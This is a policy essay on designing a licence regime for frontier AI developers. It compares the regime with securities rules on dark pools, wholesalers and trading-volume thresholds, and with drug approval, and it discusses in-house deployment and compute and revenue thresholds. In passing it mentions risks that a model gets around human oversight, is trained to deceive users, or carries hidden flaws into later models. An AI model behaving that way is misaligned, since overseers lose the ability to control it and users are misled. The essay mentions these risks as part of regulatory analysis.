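Unlicensed AI developers could also borrow, most directly by starting from an open-weight model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a developer that openly continues the training of a published model. The developer argues that this could close any remaining gap with the best closed models, and that its dependence on the original model hardly matters after a few rounds. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that this worked far better on one mathematics test than on another.

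A dark pool gets the current price almost at once, however, while an AI developer outside the licensing regime borrows capabilities that are out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the top open-weight model had the cyber capabilities that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An investor who trades at the midpoint gets a better price than the displayed one, but a customer who leaves the licensed developers may have to accept an older standard of capability, though for many uses that won't matter.

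The AI developer's dependence also ends sooner. A dark pool needs the exchanges' prices for as long as it operates, so regulators could in principle cut off its access to them. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* discusses a similar tactic against hedge funds and other unregulated firms, which often rely on banks for payments and back-up credit. According to the report, this probably wouldn't work for long, because foreign banks could supply the same services or the funds could set up their own institution. An AI authority would have even less leverage. It could try to restrict access to licensed models, but a developer that has already downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from their publisher.

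### What would slow the move

M is much larger for a frontier developer than for a broker. A broker can send its next order somewhere else in milliseconds, but a large training run ties up thousands of chips in a particular building for weeks or months, and moving to another country means finding chips, power and staff there. Such a move is also harder to undo. The dip in off-exchange trading in early 2026 lasted only months, but a developer that had built a data centre abroad to escape a licence would have little reason to come back when the rules improved.

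Frontier developers are also few. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, suggest that an industry with a handful of dominant firms may be easier to supervise, and that the rising cost of training could keep the number of firms small. But they also note that more efficient algorithms make a given level of capability cheaper to reach, and that developers can improve a finished model without repeating the expensive part of its training. Either could bring in many smaller organisations with less capacity to comply.

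Large training runs are hard to hide from whoever supplies the computing power. Carpenter and Ezell think this could let regulators detect unreported development, which would raise p. I expect this to work best for the biggest runs, because regulators can't tell what a data centre's chips are calculating just by looking at the building. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an authority watching only those five would probably miss most of the hardware.

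### What would make it worse

AI has no equivalent of the consolidated tape, which lets anyone follow the migration of share trading. Outsiders publish some figures, such as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, but computing power is a poor guide to which models a developer has trained or what they can do. Carpenter and Ezell describe the developers' own documentation as inconsistent and incomplete. They contrast this with banking, where US regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Poor records make migration more likely because they lower the chance of detection, and they could leave Congress arguing about whether it had happened.

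Released weights are another problem. The SEC can stop trading in a dark pool by shutting it down, but punishing a developer for publishing a dangerous model doesn't remove the copies, and the people who hold them have no moving costs. In a financial crisis, frightened depositors rush back to protected banks. Customers might similarly return to licensed AI developers after an accident, but that would not retrieve the released model.

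The biggest difference is probably how harm adds up. In the Australian study, dark trading did no harm to prices until it passed about a tenth of a share's daily trading, so a securities regulator can tolerate some leakage and act if it grows. The case for licensing frontier AI rests on the possibility that a single model could do great harm. If that is right, a law that covers 95 per cent of development could still fail completely, because the harmful model might be in the other 5 per cent. This lowers the amount of migration that anyone should accept, though it doesn't make migration more or less likely.

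A dangerous AI model could still cause harm in America after moving abroad, so an American authority would have less reason for relief than British bank regulators had when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office project in London. According to Goodhart and his co-authors, those regulators were relieved that the risky lending had gone elsewhere. Because models can cause harm across borders, Carpenter and Ezell think common rules across countries matter far more for AI than for drugs.

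The largest training runs would probably leave a licensing regime less readily than orders left the exchanges, at least if the licence gave access to a valuable market. Cheaper work, such as modifying open-weight models, looks much more like dark trading because it moves easily, many firms can do it, and it draws on what others have built. It is very uncertain how much the migration of this cheaper work would matter, because that depends on how much danger a cheap modification can add.

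### Drug approval as a rival model

Several proposals for AI licensing draw on drug regulation instead. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme based on the American regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. It would require approval to train a model, release its weights or offer online access to it. Mark and Scher expect slow agency procedures to be one of the main obstacles.

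Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. For example, a drug company tests a new drug on animals and then in several phases of human trials. It sends the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to allow sales and can demand more studies or withdraw the drug afterwards.

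FDA drug approval is a closer match than exchange registration for a single product that could do serious harm. A drug company has to return to the FDA with each new drug. Since the newest drugs tend to earn the most, even a profitable company has good reason to behave well in front of the agency. Frontier developers depend on a stream of new models, so the same incentive might work on them.

Drug approval is also harder to avoid than exchange registration. Insurers unofficially help enforce it because they generally pay only for listed products from recognised providers. In the terms of the decision rule, V is nearly the whole market, although some trade continues without approval, for example in supplements. Looser rules abroad did not lower standards either. European countries long demanded less evidence than the US, but Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe moved towards the American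 approach. This is good evidence against assuming that activity or regulation always drifts towards the weakest regime.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless find that the drug-approval model fits AI badly in several places. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong. There are established ways to measure liver damage, for instance, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable list of dangers for frontier AI, let alone their probabilities. Developers try to provoke their models into misbehaving, but these tests tend to find dangers that people have already imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness, as they did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.

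The FDA can also see that a trial is taking place, whereas an AI developer can test a model privately and report what it likes. Even the FDA struggles to oversee a product once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

The timing of approval is also harder to settle for AI than for drugs. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without much risk, but Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, worry that unreleased models could be stolen. They raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run or for the data centre itself.

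They leave open the possibility of approval. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on the market, and review before sale began only in the 1930s. Lighter rules for AI could similarly help regulators build up the knowledge they need to use a veto. They acknowledge the objection that the worst harm might happen before then.

Perhaps the most basic difficulty is deciding what the regulator is approving. A drug's molecule is the same in every pill, but a developer or customer can change what an AI model can do by retraining part of it or connecting it to other software. Carpenter and Ezell see no settled point at which the result becomes a new product that needs fresh approval.

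## Define what needs a licence, including in-house use

A law that licenses AI models one by one needs a way to tell a new model from a modified old one. A legislature could avoid that problem by licensing the developer or specific activities instead. The choice matters because a definition can leave out more than any exemption does, as happened when the definition of an exchange left out wholesalers.

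### How the SEC defined an exchange

The 1934 Act describes an exchange as a marketplace for "bringing together purchasers and sellers of securities", or for otherwise performing "the functions commonly performed by a stock exchange". Those words fitted trading floors well enough, but by the 1990s electronic systems were matching orders and helping to set prices while the SEC regulated them as broker-dealers. The SEC's 1998 release cites Instinet, a private electronic market where dealers quoted better prices than they offered the public.

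The wording of the Act looks broad enough to cover a system like Instinet, but the SEC's reading kept exchanges and broker-dealers in fairly rigid categories. In 1996 Congress gave the SEC a general power to exempt firms from the Act. This made a wider reading practical, because the SEC could now call a system an exchange without imposing every duty of one. In 1998 the SEC adopted Rule 3b-16, which uses the functional test described earlier, under which an exchange brings together the orders of many buyers and sellers using established, non-discretionary methods.

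Each part of the test excludes something. The SEC first wrote "multiple parties", but changed this to "multiple buyers and sellers" after commenters asked about companies that sell their own securities directly to investors. The new wording excludes such a company because it is the only seller, even if it has thousands of buyers.

"Non-discretionary" means that fixed rules, rather than somebody's judgement, decide how orders trade. When a pension fund asks a broker's block desk to sell a million shares, the desk may telephone likely buyers, take some of the shares itself and negotiate the price, so it isn't an exchange. POSIT, which matched customers' orders at set times using prices from other markets, did meet the test. The SEC said it brought buyers and sellers together under fixed rules, even if, as its defenders had argued, it discovered no prices of its own.

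The SEC also tried to stop companies from escaping the test by relabelling or splitting their business. An "order" includes any firm willingness to trade, even if the venue marks its customers' messages "not firm". If customers almost always go through with the trades they have indicated, the SEC treats those indications as orders. An organisation that arranges for separate companies to supply the pieces of a trading system is responsible for the whole system.

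Rule 3b-16 then excludes, among others, systems that only pass orders on to another venue. It also excludes a registered market maker that displays its own quotes along with its customers' orders and trades against them. The most relevant exclusion here covers systems in which customers trade only against the bids and offers of a single dealer.

Suppose a wholesaler receives 600 orders to buy 100 shares of a company and 400 orders to sell 100, all in one minute. An exchange could match 400 of the buyers with the 400 sellers. The wholesaler instead buys 40,000 shares from the sellers and sells 60,000 to the buyers, so it needs only 20,000 shares from its own stock. In effect, 40,000 shares have passed from one investor to another, as they would have on an exchange. But the wholesaler was the buyer or seller in all 1,000 trades, so multiple buyers and multiple sellers never traded with each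 other.

The SEC did close off one version of this by treating a system that matches two customers as having multiple buyers and sellers, even if the operator then steps between them only to settle the trade. A wholesaler seems to stay outside the definition because it takes each trade onto its own books at its own risk, perhaps for less than a second. The SEC regarded the regular use of a firm's own capital as traditional dealer business. The distinction is reasonable, but it meant that a test based on function stopped applying once a firm did the work in-house.

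### Attempts to redraw the line

In January 2022 the SEC proposed to widen its definition of an exchange again. The proposal mainly concerned "communication protocol systems", on which buyers and sellers negotiate without relying only on firm orders, for instance by asking several dealers for a price. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Changes to Regulation ATS for Communication Protocol Systems* (2022), the SEC thought these systems did much the same job as exchanges and ATSs but did not give users the same protections. Wink, Paz and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *SEC Proposes to Expand the Definition of an Exchange* that some of the platforms had not previously been required to register.

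The proposal would have replaced "orders" with "trading interest" and covered a system that "makes available" trading methods, where the existing rule covers one that "uses" them. An analysis on JD Supra explains that the SEC wanted the second change because the new systems play a more passive role. But the SEC never defined a communication protocol system, and SIFMA raised this when it opposed the plan, according to Markets Media's *SIFMA Opposes Proposed Changes to Exchange Definition* (2022). The complaint seems fair, because a vague definition leaves a firm unsure whether it needs a licence at all, which is a more basic problem than being unsure how to qualify for an exemption.

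The SEC asked for comments twice more, and the second time, in 2023, it added an analysis of crypto trading systems. The SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) withdrew the proposed rule in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals, so any new attempt will need a new proposal. The Block's *SEC plans crypto rule changes for exchanges and broker dealers* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the SEC was considering new changes to its exchange rules, this time to clarify how they apply to crypto.

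The same notice ended an SEC attempt to regulate wholesalers directly, without calling them exchanges. The Order Competition Rule, proposed in the winter of 2022–23, would have barred certain firms from filling some individual investors' orders in-house until other traders had a chance to compete for them in an auction.

A third effort failed because courts limit how far an agency can reinterpret a statute's definition. In February 2024 the SEC adopted rules that would have made more trading firms register as dealers. According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a federal court in Texas struck them down that November, holding that under the 1934 Act a dealer must have customers.

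The SEC has since narrowed the definition of an exchange. In September 2026 it gave a five-year exemption to some venues for "tokenised" shares, which are versions of listed shares that trade on a blockchain. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) sets out the conditions the venues must meet.

Regulators can widen a definition later, as the SEC did in 1998. The withdrawals in 2025 also came under a new SEC chairman with different priorities. Still, the boundary around single dealers has lasted for almost three decades, and businesses that grow up outside a boundary have good reason to defend it. Drafters of an AI law should probably expect its first definition to last.

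### The model, the developer or the activity

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare rules triggered by a model, by the way somebody uses it and by the company that develops it. They favour the company. (They don't argue for licensing as such. The duties they consider range from disclosure to something like the operating licences of nuclear power stations.)

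Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to work through a problem before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but they think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

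A better threshold would not solve the other problems they raise. One is that danger can come from a combination of models. Suppose a developer has a very capable model with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker one with that knowledge. Each might pass a safety review alone, but the first could use the second's knowledge. Danger can also come from something other than a finished model, such as a powerful training method that a developer guards so badly that a foreign government steals it.

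Requiring a licence for any model that shows dangerous abilities would be a poor substitute for technical thresholds, because it would give developers a reason not to test for those abilities. The public currently relies heavily on developers to do this testing.

Rules for particular uses have a different weakness, because they can put duties on businesses that don't know how a model was trained. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill could have applied to a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The business would also have had no way to tell whether a developer had accidentally trained a model to deceive users.

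Their alternative would cover any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A covered developer might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found, and separately before any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. This would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new combination of old models.

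They compare this with how the US regulates banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after shipping it, so it makes sense to approve the drug itself. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI model that millions of people reach through its developer's computers looks more like the bank's product, since the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which permanently leave the developer's control.

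A developer could try to avoid needing a licence by splitting itself up, so that a company spending $1.2 billion a year became two spending $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with this elsewhere, for example by treating banks under common control as one, and that a split that existed only on paper would be easy to spot among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. The SEC's rule on trading systems assembled from several companies' parts is a similar remedy. Treating the companies as one seems a good answer to paper splits, but it would be harder to do when a developer hands work to companies it doesn't control.

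They are more worried that a spending trigger will miss many of the organisations with dangerous capabilities if those capabilities become cheap. They believe the largest developers would still need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. This is a large gap for a licensing law, because modifying an existing model is the kind of work most likely to move outside the licence.

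Licensing only the developer also makes enforcement harder. Revoking the licence of a company whose models run inside hospitals and banks would disrupt all of its customers, whereas refusing permission for one model delays only that product. The authority might therefore never dare to revoke a licence.

Securities law requires broker-dealers to register as firms and separately requires registration for operating an exchange. A wholesaler that does not have to register as an exchange must still register as a broker-dealer, and therefore report its trades and submit to inspections. Under an AI law with a single trigger, such as releasing a model, a developer that avoided the trigger would face no comparable requirements. So there is a good case for registering large developers whatever they do, and separately requiring permission for their riskiest activities.

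### When the developer is its own customer

Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model inside its own organisation without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. They also explain that in-house use can be riskier than public use because staff often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which will comply with any request. An in-house model may also have permission, which no outside customer would get, to change the company's software or start training runs.

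In-house use can escape licensing in the same way as wholesaling. If an AI law defines deployment as giving outsiders access, a developer that uses its model only in-house never deploys it, so it doesn't need an exemption to avoid the licence.

If only releases need a licence, slow approval makes in-house use more attractive. A developer that waits 90 days for approval loses 90 days of sales but can use the model in-house throughout. The longer the review takes, the further the developer's in-house models can get ahead of the ones the public and the authority have seen.

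The resemblance is limited because in-house AI use has no outside customer and produces no public record. A wholesaler's outside customer can compare the price of each trade with the public quotes, and the trade appears on the consolidated tape.

In-house use also isn't necessarily activity that has moved to escape licensing. When a wholesaler fills an order, an exchange doesn't get it, but a developer can both use a model in-house and sell it. Developers would also do a great deal of in-house work even if no licence were required. A rise in in-house use would therefore be poor evidence that developers were avoiding the law.

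In-house use could also cause a kind of harm that has no close parallel in wholesaling. Kwon and Casper stress that in-house models help build later models, so a hidden flaw in one could affect products the developer releases much later. The main reason to license in-house use is the damage it might do, directly or through later models, and the risk of evasion is a further reason.

A closer match to the wholesaler is a developer that sells work done by an unreleased model. A drug company might send it a chemistry problem, and the developer's staff would run the model and send back the answer. The customer deals only with the developer and never uses the model, just as the investor deals only with the wholesaler and never reaches the market. If a law defined release as giving outsiders access to the model, this business might well not count as release.

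### How four laws treat in-house use

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. None of the three enacted laws makes a developer get permission before using a model in-house. The federal bill, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to a licence. It would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme and ban those that didn't comply from deploying their systems.

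They found three kinds of gap. A law may not make clear whether it covers in-house use. It may set checks at fixed points even though the model keeps changing. And the authority may have no way to learn which in-house models exist. The table summarises their findings.

| Law | Is in-house use covered? | When must the developer reassess a changed model? | What does the authority learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
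| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, once a developer puts a system into service for its own use | After a material change, as judged by the developer | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| California SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Under criteria the developer sets, with summaries of in-house risks every quarter | Confidential summaries, and incidents within 15 days; no register of developers |
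| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but only for models with a link to New York | As in California | Confidential summaries, and incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers but not of their in-house systems |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developers must take part, but the ban applies only to release outside | No clear trigger, as the bill treats deployment as a single event | Code, data and model weights on request, if the authority knows whom to ask |

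Whether the EU AI Act covers in-house models depends on several provisions read together. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", but it mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that precede the articles), however, a provider that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most in-house models in real use, but note that important boundaries remain untested.

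California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and add separate duties for in-house use. A large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also review those assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

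Quarterly summaries can also miss large changes that build up gradually. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a developer assesses in January and then retrains slightly every day in February, while connecting it to more and more of the company's tools. By March the model might be able to do much more, but no single change was big enough to report. The next summary would contain the developer's conclusions without the test data behind them, and neither law gives the authority an independent way to check those conclusions.

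SB 53 does have one advantage, in that it protects employees who report risks. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. Employees may be the only people who could reveal a problem with a model used only in-house.

The federal bill covers anyone developing an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which arguably includes a system that automates a company's own research. But its ban on deployment can't affect a model that stays inside the company, because the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper say that a developer that keeps its model in-house could break its duty to take part for years undetected. The Energy Department could demand the model's weights, but only if it already knew that the developer had a model worth demanding.

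New York's register of developers would help with that. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. This is closer to compulsory notice than to a licence, but an authority has to know which developers exist before it can license them. The federal bill has not become law.

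### Release or first use

A licensing law could start from either of these clauses, both written here as illustrations:

> **Release clause.** A covered developer must not give any person outside its organisation access to a frontier model unless it holds a licence for that model.

> **First-use clause.** A covered developer shall not use a frontier model, or let anyone else use it, for any purpose except training or testing that model, unless it holds a licence for that model.

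Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and tests it for two weeks. On 15 March its programmers start using the model to write the company's software. In May the model begins designing experiments for its successor, and on 1 October customers get access. The release clause requires a licence by 1 October, and the first-use clause requires one by 15 March, six and a half months earlier. If the developer never sells the model, the release clause never applies.

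Under the release clause, a developer could also keep its strongest model in-house, use that model's answers to train a smaller one, and apply for a licence only for the smaller model. The first-use clause would require a licence for the stronger model too, because using it to produce training data for another model is neither training nor testing it. The clause would also cover a developer that sells an unreleased model's answers to a drug company.

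An authority that started with the release clause might find it hard to extend the clause to in-house use later. If it interpreted "access" by "any person outside" to include the developer's own programmers, a court could reject that reading, much as the Texas court rejected the SEC's idea of a dealer without customers. A legislature that wants to cover in-house use should write that into the statute.

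The release clause is easier to enforce because release is a public event with a date. In-house use often has no clear beginning. Kwon and Casper describe models that move gradually from experiments to work the company depends on. Under the first-use clause, a developer could call almost any in-house use a test.

The SEC judges whether an order is "firm" by what customers do in practice, whatever label the venue uses. An AI authority could judge such claims similarly, by asking what happens to a model's output. If programmers measure the quality of the model's code and then throw it away, that looks like a test. If nearly all of the code goes into the company's products, the model is in use, even if the project is still officially an experiment.

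Smith wanted permission to be required at an earlier stage, partly because a model could be stolen during training. Neither clause would protect against that. The first-use clause shortens the unlicensed period, but that period still includes the training run.

### The case against covering research

Developers learn what a model can do largely by running it. If they needed a licence before running it at all, the authority would be asking for evidence they could not yet lawfully collect. The first-use clause exempts testing to avoid this problem, but the exemption covers only tests of the model itself. A researcher would still need a licence to use one model to look for flaws in another, although a safety law should presumably encourage such work.

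The problem gets worse as models multiply, and one in-house model can quickly become many variants, each adapted to a different purpose. If a research team made 40 variants in a year and the law treated each as a new model, the authority would receive 40 applications from that team, most for models the team had already abandoned. Researchers might respond by trying fewer ideas. Kwon and Casper recognise that overly broad rules could discourage useful experiments, and that detailed disclosures could expose trade secrets if they leaked.

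The EU has a narrow exclusion for systems that a developer builds and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, a model that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that speeds up the development of commercial products. The "sole purpose" condition makes the exclusion hard to abuse, but a frontier developer's research nearly always has some commercial purpose, so much ordinary research would fall outside it.

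The SEC had a similar problem in 1998 with brokers' internal systems. It had proposed a special exclusion for them, but found them so hard to tell apart that it set no specific requirements for most of them and relied on its general test of discretion. That worked tolerably for brokers, who were already registered. An AI authority that relied on a general test would need developers to be registered too, or it wouldn't know whose research to ask about.

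Kwon and Casper suggest two other ways to decide when in-house use needs a licence. A law could base the requirement on whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems and whether it runs with weaker safeguards. This follows the risk quite closely, but the authority would mostly have to rely on the developer's answers. The law could instead limit the total computing power that a developer may use to run an unlicensed model. That limit is easier to measure and harder to dispute, but it could stop a large, harmless experiment while allowing a short, dangerous one.

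Research could be exempt from licensing while it stayed below a computing limit and the model had no access to sensitive systems. Above that limit, the developer would have to apply for a licence, whatever it called the work. A safety team could then run thousands of short tests without a licence, but a company could not have its whole programming staff rely on an unlicensed model for months and call that research.

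## Set the size thresholds

A licensing law needs size thresholds to separate frontier developers from everyone else, including the computing limit below which research is exempt. Regulation ATS has used such thresholds since 1998, so its history provides some evidence of how firms can stay below them.

### The tiers of Regulation ATS

A trading system with less than 5 per cent of the volume in every security it handles has light duties. Under the 1998 rules, it had to file a notice of operation and quarterly reports, keep an audit trail and avoid words such as "exchange" in its name. The SEC wanted new markets to be able to start without heavy burdens. (The public description that systems trading listed shares must now file came later.)

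The heavier duties, to display prices and offer fair access, begin at 5 per cent of a stock's trading volume. The fair access threshold was originally 20 per cent, but the SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) lowered it to 5. For a stock with a daily volume of 10 million shares, the threshold fell from 2 million shares to 500,000. The SEC then delayed compliance by thirty days while it dealt with questions about how the new threshold applied to different kinds of business.

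Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 301(b)(5) under Regulation ATS* (2020), a venue counts shares rather than dollars, and counts each company's shares separately. If it passes 5 per cent in 15 companies, it must provide fair access in those 15 only. The duty applies when the venue has been over 5 per cent in at least four of the previous six months. In the staff's example, a venue that is over 5 per cent in January, February, April and June must comply in July. If it falls below 5 per cent in July, it need not comply in August, because only three of the previous six months then count.

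Because of the window, one busy month does not impose new duties on a venue. But a venue could also handle 12 per cent of a share's trading for three months, then 4.9 per cent for the next three, and repeat the pattern indefinitely without having to provide fair access.

A venue that stays at 4.9 per cent can refuse customers without explaining why, charge similar customers different fees and, if it displays orders, show them only to subscribers. Above the threshold, it has to justify its choice of customers and services under written standards. The trades that take it over the threshold could therefore cost it more than they earn, and it could avoid them by refusing further orders in that stock until the month ends.

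Some dark pools can exceed the 5 per cent threshold without taking on the display or fair-access duties. The display duty applies only to a system that shows orders to someone other than its own staff. The fair-access rule excludes a system that matches customers' hidden orders with each other at prices taken from the public data. Such a midpoint pool could handle 30 per cent of a share's trading and owe neither duty, although it would lose the fair-access exclusion if its operator traded against the customers. The SEC has a separate power to make a dominant system register as an exchange. A drafter who copied the 5 per cent figure without checking the exclusions would badly overestimate how much trading it covers.

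### One operator, two pools

Suppose 10 million shares of a company trade each day, and one broker runs two dark pools that each trade 400,000 of them. Neither pool qualifies for the exclusion. The broker handles 8 per cent of the trading, but the threshold applies to each pool separately, so neither, at 4 per cent, has to offer fair access. If the broker merged the pools, the same trades would put the combined pool well over the threshold.

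The SEC (2022) proposed to close this gap when it tried to widen the definition of an exchange. For the fair-access test, it would have combined the trading volume of all systems run by one broker-dealer or by affiliated broker-dealers. Anyone able to vote 25 per cent of a firm's shares would normally have counted as controlling it. Both pools in the example would then have had to provide fair access, as would an operator that kept 5 per cent of the trading in one pool for three months and then moved it to the other for three more.

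However, the proposal would have added volumes together only for fair access. Two pools at 4 per cent each could still have shown orders to their subscribers while keeping their prices out of the public data.

One commenter objected that each system is unique, and that a firm may run several because they serve different business units or use different technology. The SEC replied that pools with a common operator usually work as parts of one business, often with the same staff and the same rules on who may join. The SEC seems right, because a customer whom the operator excludes from both pools loses access to 8 per cent of the trading, whatever software each pool uses.

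It is less clear that operators were exploiting the gap. The SEC estimated from trading data that adding up volumes across pools would not bring any existing smaller pool under the rule for the first time. Perhaps fair access is too light a burden to be worth avoiding, or operators can already avoid it more easily through the exclusion for hidden customer orders. An AI licence that could delay a major product for months would give developers a much stronger reason to split their work. The SEC's plan to add up volumes ended when it withdrew its redefinition of an exchange, so each pool is still counted separately.

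### How companies behave near a line

The rules for companies that list their shares provide better evidence of deliberate avoidance. Many of these rules depend on a company's public float, the value of its shares held by outside investors. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) studied three thresholds. From 1992 to 2008, companies below $25 million could disclose less. From 2002, those below $75 million were exempt from a costly requirement to have an outside auditor check their internal controls. From 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million got relief from both kinds of rule.

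The study used the public floats in US listed companies' annual reports for 1994 to 2018. For each threshold, it compared the distribution of company sizes in years when the threshold applied and years when it did not. When a threshold applied, companies clustered just below it and their number dropped sharply just above it. In other years the distribution was smooth. Companies did not cluster around figures with no rule attached.

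Companies near the threshold mostly reduced their measured size without changing their business much. They replaced share capital with debt and paid out more to shareholders. Bad news tends to lower the share price, and these companies were more likely to release it in the second quarter, when the float is measured, but not in the third. Their investment and insiders' holdings stayed about the same.

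To estimate what the rules cost, Ewens and colleagues used the fact that avoidance costs something too. A company that shrinks its float ends up with more debt than it would like, and this becomes expensive quickly as the company gets further from its natural size. In simplified form, a company whose float would naturally be z stays below a threshold T if

A × z × (1 − T/z)² < k

Here k is the yearly cost of complying with the rule, and A combines the interest rate with other features of the company's finances. Suppose A is 0.02, the threshold is $75 million and compliance costs $125,000 a year. Only the threshold is a real figure. Staying below it would cost about $6,000 a year for a company with a natural float of $80 million, and $50,000 for one at $90 million. At $100 million, avoidance costs $125,000, the same as compliance, so larger companies comply.

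The study applied this reasoning in reverse. It used the amount of clustering to find the company that was indifferent between avoiding the rule and complying, then inferred the cost of the rule from that company's cost of extra debt. For the median company, the present cost of all the rules together was 4.1 per cent of its market value.

This suggests that fairly modest costs are enough to make companies near a threshold manage their size, at least when the measure is easy to change. But the effect on the market as a whole was small. Ewens and colleagues found that removing all of these costs would undo only 7.4 per cent of the fall in the rate at which private companies went public after 2000.

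The size of the change in duties at the threshold also mattered. Before 2012, companies below $700 million already had 15 extra days to file some reports, but companies did not cluster at that threshold until it brought much more valuable relief. That is a good reason for an AI law to add duties in several small steps, although an outright requirement to get permission is hard to introduce gradually.

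This method wouldn't work for frontier AI developers, because it needs thousands of companies and there are only a handful at the frontier. An authority that suspected avoidance would have to examine the records of individual training runs instead. Collecting those records before any threshold took effect would help, because the authority could then compare later runs with earlier ones.

### Where the AI lines are

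The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue that its model does not. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California, New York and Illinois all set a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The heaviest duties in these states' laws apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

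The same analysis covers the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would keep the 10^26 threshold but treat a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue.

In July 2025 Anthropic, itself a developer, proposed transparency rules for the largest developers and suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital.

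| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 operations for a model presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027 | 10^26 operations for a frontier model; $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue |
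| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs |
| Anthropic's suggestion | Developer's proposal | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion spent on research or capital |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustration | Academic proposal | $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

The enacted thresholds trigger duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, but none triggers a licence requirement. Developers may therefore react more strongly to a licensing threshold than their response to the existing ones suggests.

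If a law covers only developers that exceed two thresholds, a developer can escape it by staying below either one. A start-up with $2 billion from investors, $10 million in revenue and the most capable model in the world would not count as a frontier developer under the federal draft. It would under the state laws, but without the heaviest duties. Requiring developers to exceed only one threshold would cover the start-up, but it would also cover every supermarket chain with enough revenue that trained a small model to forecast demand. Revenue therefore only makes sense as an additional test, whereas computing power and AI spending could each be enough to bring a developer under the law.

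Counting the models above each line is difficult because outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute from hints. A trading venue, by contrast, can calculate its share of the market from public data. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25, and there must be many more by now. There is no comparably firm figure for 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025 that it was not publicly known whether OpenAI's o1 or o3, two of the best-known models of the time, had crossed it.

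### What each measure catches

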